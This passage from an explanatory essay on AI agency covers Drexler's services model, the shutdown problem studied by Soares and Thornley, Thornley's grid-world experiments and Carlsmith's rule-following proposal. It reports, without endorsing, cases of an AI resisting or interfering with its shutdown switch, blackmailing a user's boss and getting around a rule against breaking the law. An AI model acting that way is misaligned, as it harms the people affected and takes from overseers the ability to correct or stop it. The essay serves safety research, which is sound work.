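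But Heylighen also says that an AI might try to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss, and he relies on further training to prevent that. So he accepts that a helpful system can choose a harmful means to an ordinary goal. He thinks AIs won't seek dominance because, unlike animals, they didn't evolve by competing for food and status, but Omohundro's argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on a drive for dominance.

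### Services instead of an agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute instead expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task. To build a bridge, for example, people might use one service to propose designs, another to test them and a third to estimate costs, then choose a design themselves. Services could also help engineers build better services, so AI could improve very quickly without any single agent rewriting itself.

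Drexler's picture shows that great capability doesn't have to come from one agent with one lasting goal, but it doesn't show that people will avoid building such agents. A company could link one service that monitors sales with others that propose and carry out changes, and leave them running in a loop. The whole system might then persistently pursue higher sales even though none of its parts does. Carlsmith's definition of planning, written partly in response to Drexler, covers a planner made of many systems that don't plan individually, as well as one that plans only when it has a task.

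### Accepting shutdown

The utility maximizer has also influenced which safety problems look hard. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to design a useful agent that lets people switch it off. A maximizer has a reason to disable the switch if it gets more utility from staying on, and a reason to press the switch itself if it gets more from shutdown. The designers can try to make the two utilities exactly equal, but then even a slight advantage for either option gives the agent a reason to interfere with the switch again.

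A gap in the agent's preferences is less delicate, because slightly improving one option, like adding the extra dollar to the Fabergé egg, usually doesn't close it. Thornley proposes giving an AI such a gap between running for a short time and running for a long time. The AI would still prefer better results to worse ones whenever the running time is the same.

Suppose an AI earns 10 dollars if its operators switch it off at noon and 20 if it runs until evening, and each is equally likely. For 1 dollar, it can reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 1 percent. A maximizer compares the averages, which are 15 dollars without paying and 18.90 with, so it pays. Thornley's agent compares noon with noon and evening with evening:

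| Shutdown time | Earnings if it doesn't pay | Earnings if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | $10 | $9 |
| Evening | $20 | $19 |

The agent leaves the switch alone because paying makes it worse off in both rows and it ignores the change in the odds. Thornley has proved that agents with his kind of gap ignore the odds in this way if they meet some further conditions.

In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents earned less if they kept choosing the same running time across rounds, so the best strategy was to vary the running time at random and collect as many coins as possible in the time available. The agents learned to do both. Later experiments extended the method to larger networks and a language model, with similar results in situations not seen in training.

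Random choices are only indirect evidence of a gap. An agent that could remember earlier rounds might alternate between options to maximize its total reward, so the experimenters kept that information from it. In a grid world, the agent also cannot rewrite itself, deceive its trainers or build a successor that lacks the gap.

An agent that ignored its chances of running longer would also refuse to spend the dollar in the example on a repair that kept the machine from breaking down at noon. Designers might avoid this problem by having the agent ignore only the odds of shutdowns that people order, but it would then have to distinguish those reliably from breakdowns. An AI that accepts shutdown can still do harm before anyone shuts it down.

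Carlsmith thinks research on shutdown has suffered from focusing too much on agents with a single, unchanging utility function. He would rather have an AI check whether each action follows its instructions and reject any that doesn't. Such an AI wouldn't disobey now in order to obey more often later, just as some people won't tell a lie today even to avoid telling five next week.

No single fixed goal explains that behavior well, and someone might be able to exploit it. Carlsmith replies that the size of the loss matters. A person who wants to succeed usually gains more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences perfectly consistent, and the same may be true of an AI. But he agrees that one difficulty remains even if the AI isn't a utility maximizer. An AI that works hard to make money will, at least sometimes, make more if it finds a way around a rule against breaking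 the law, so its developers need the rule to constrain the AI even then.
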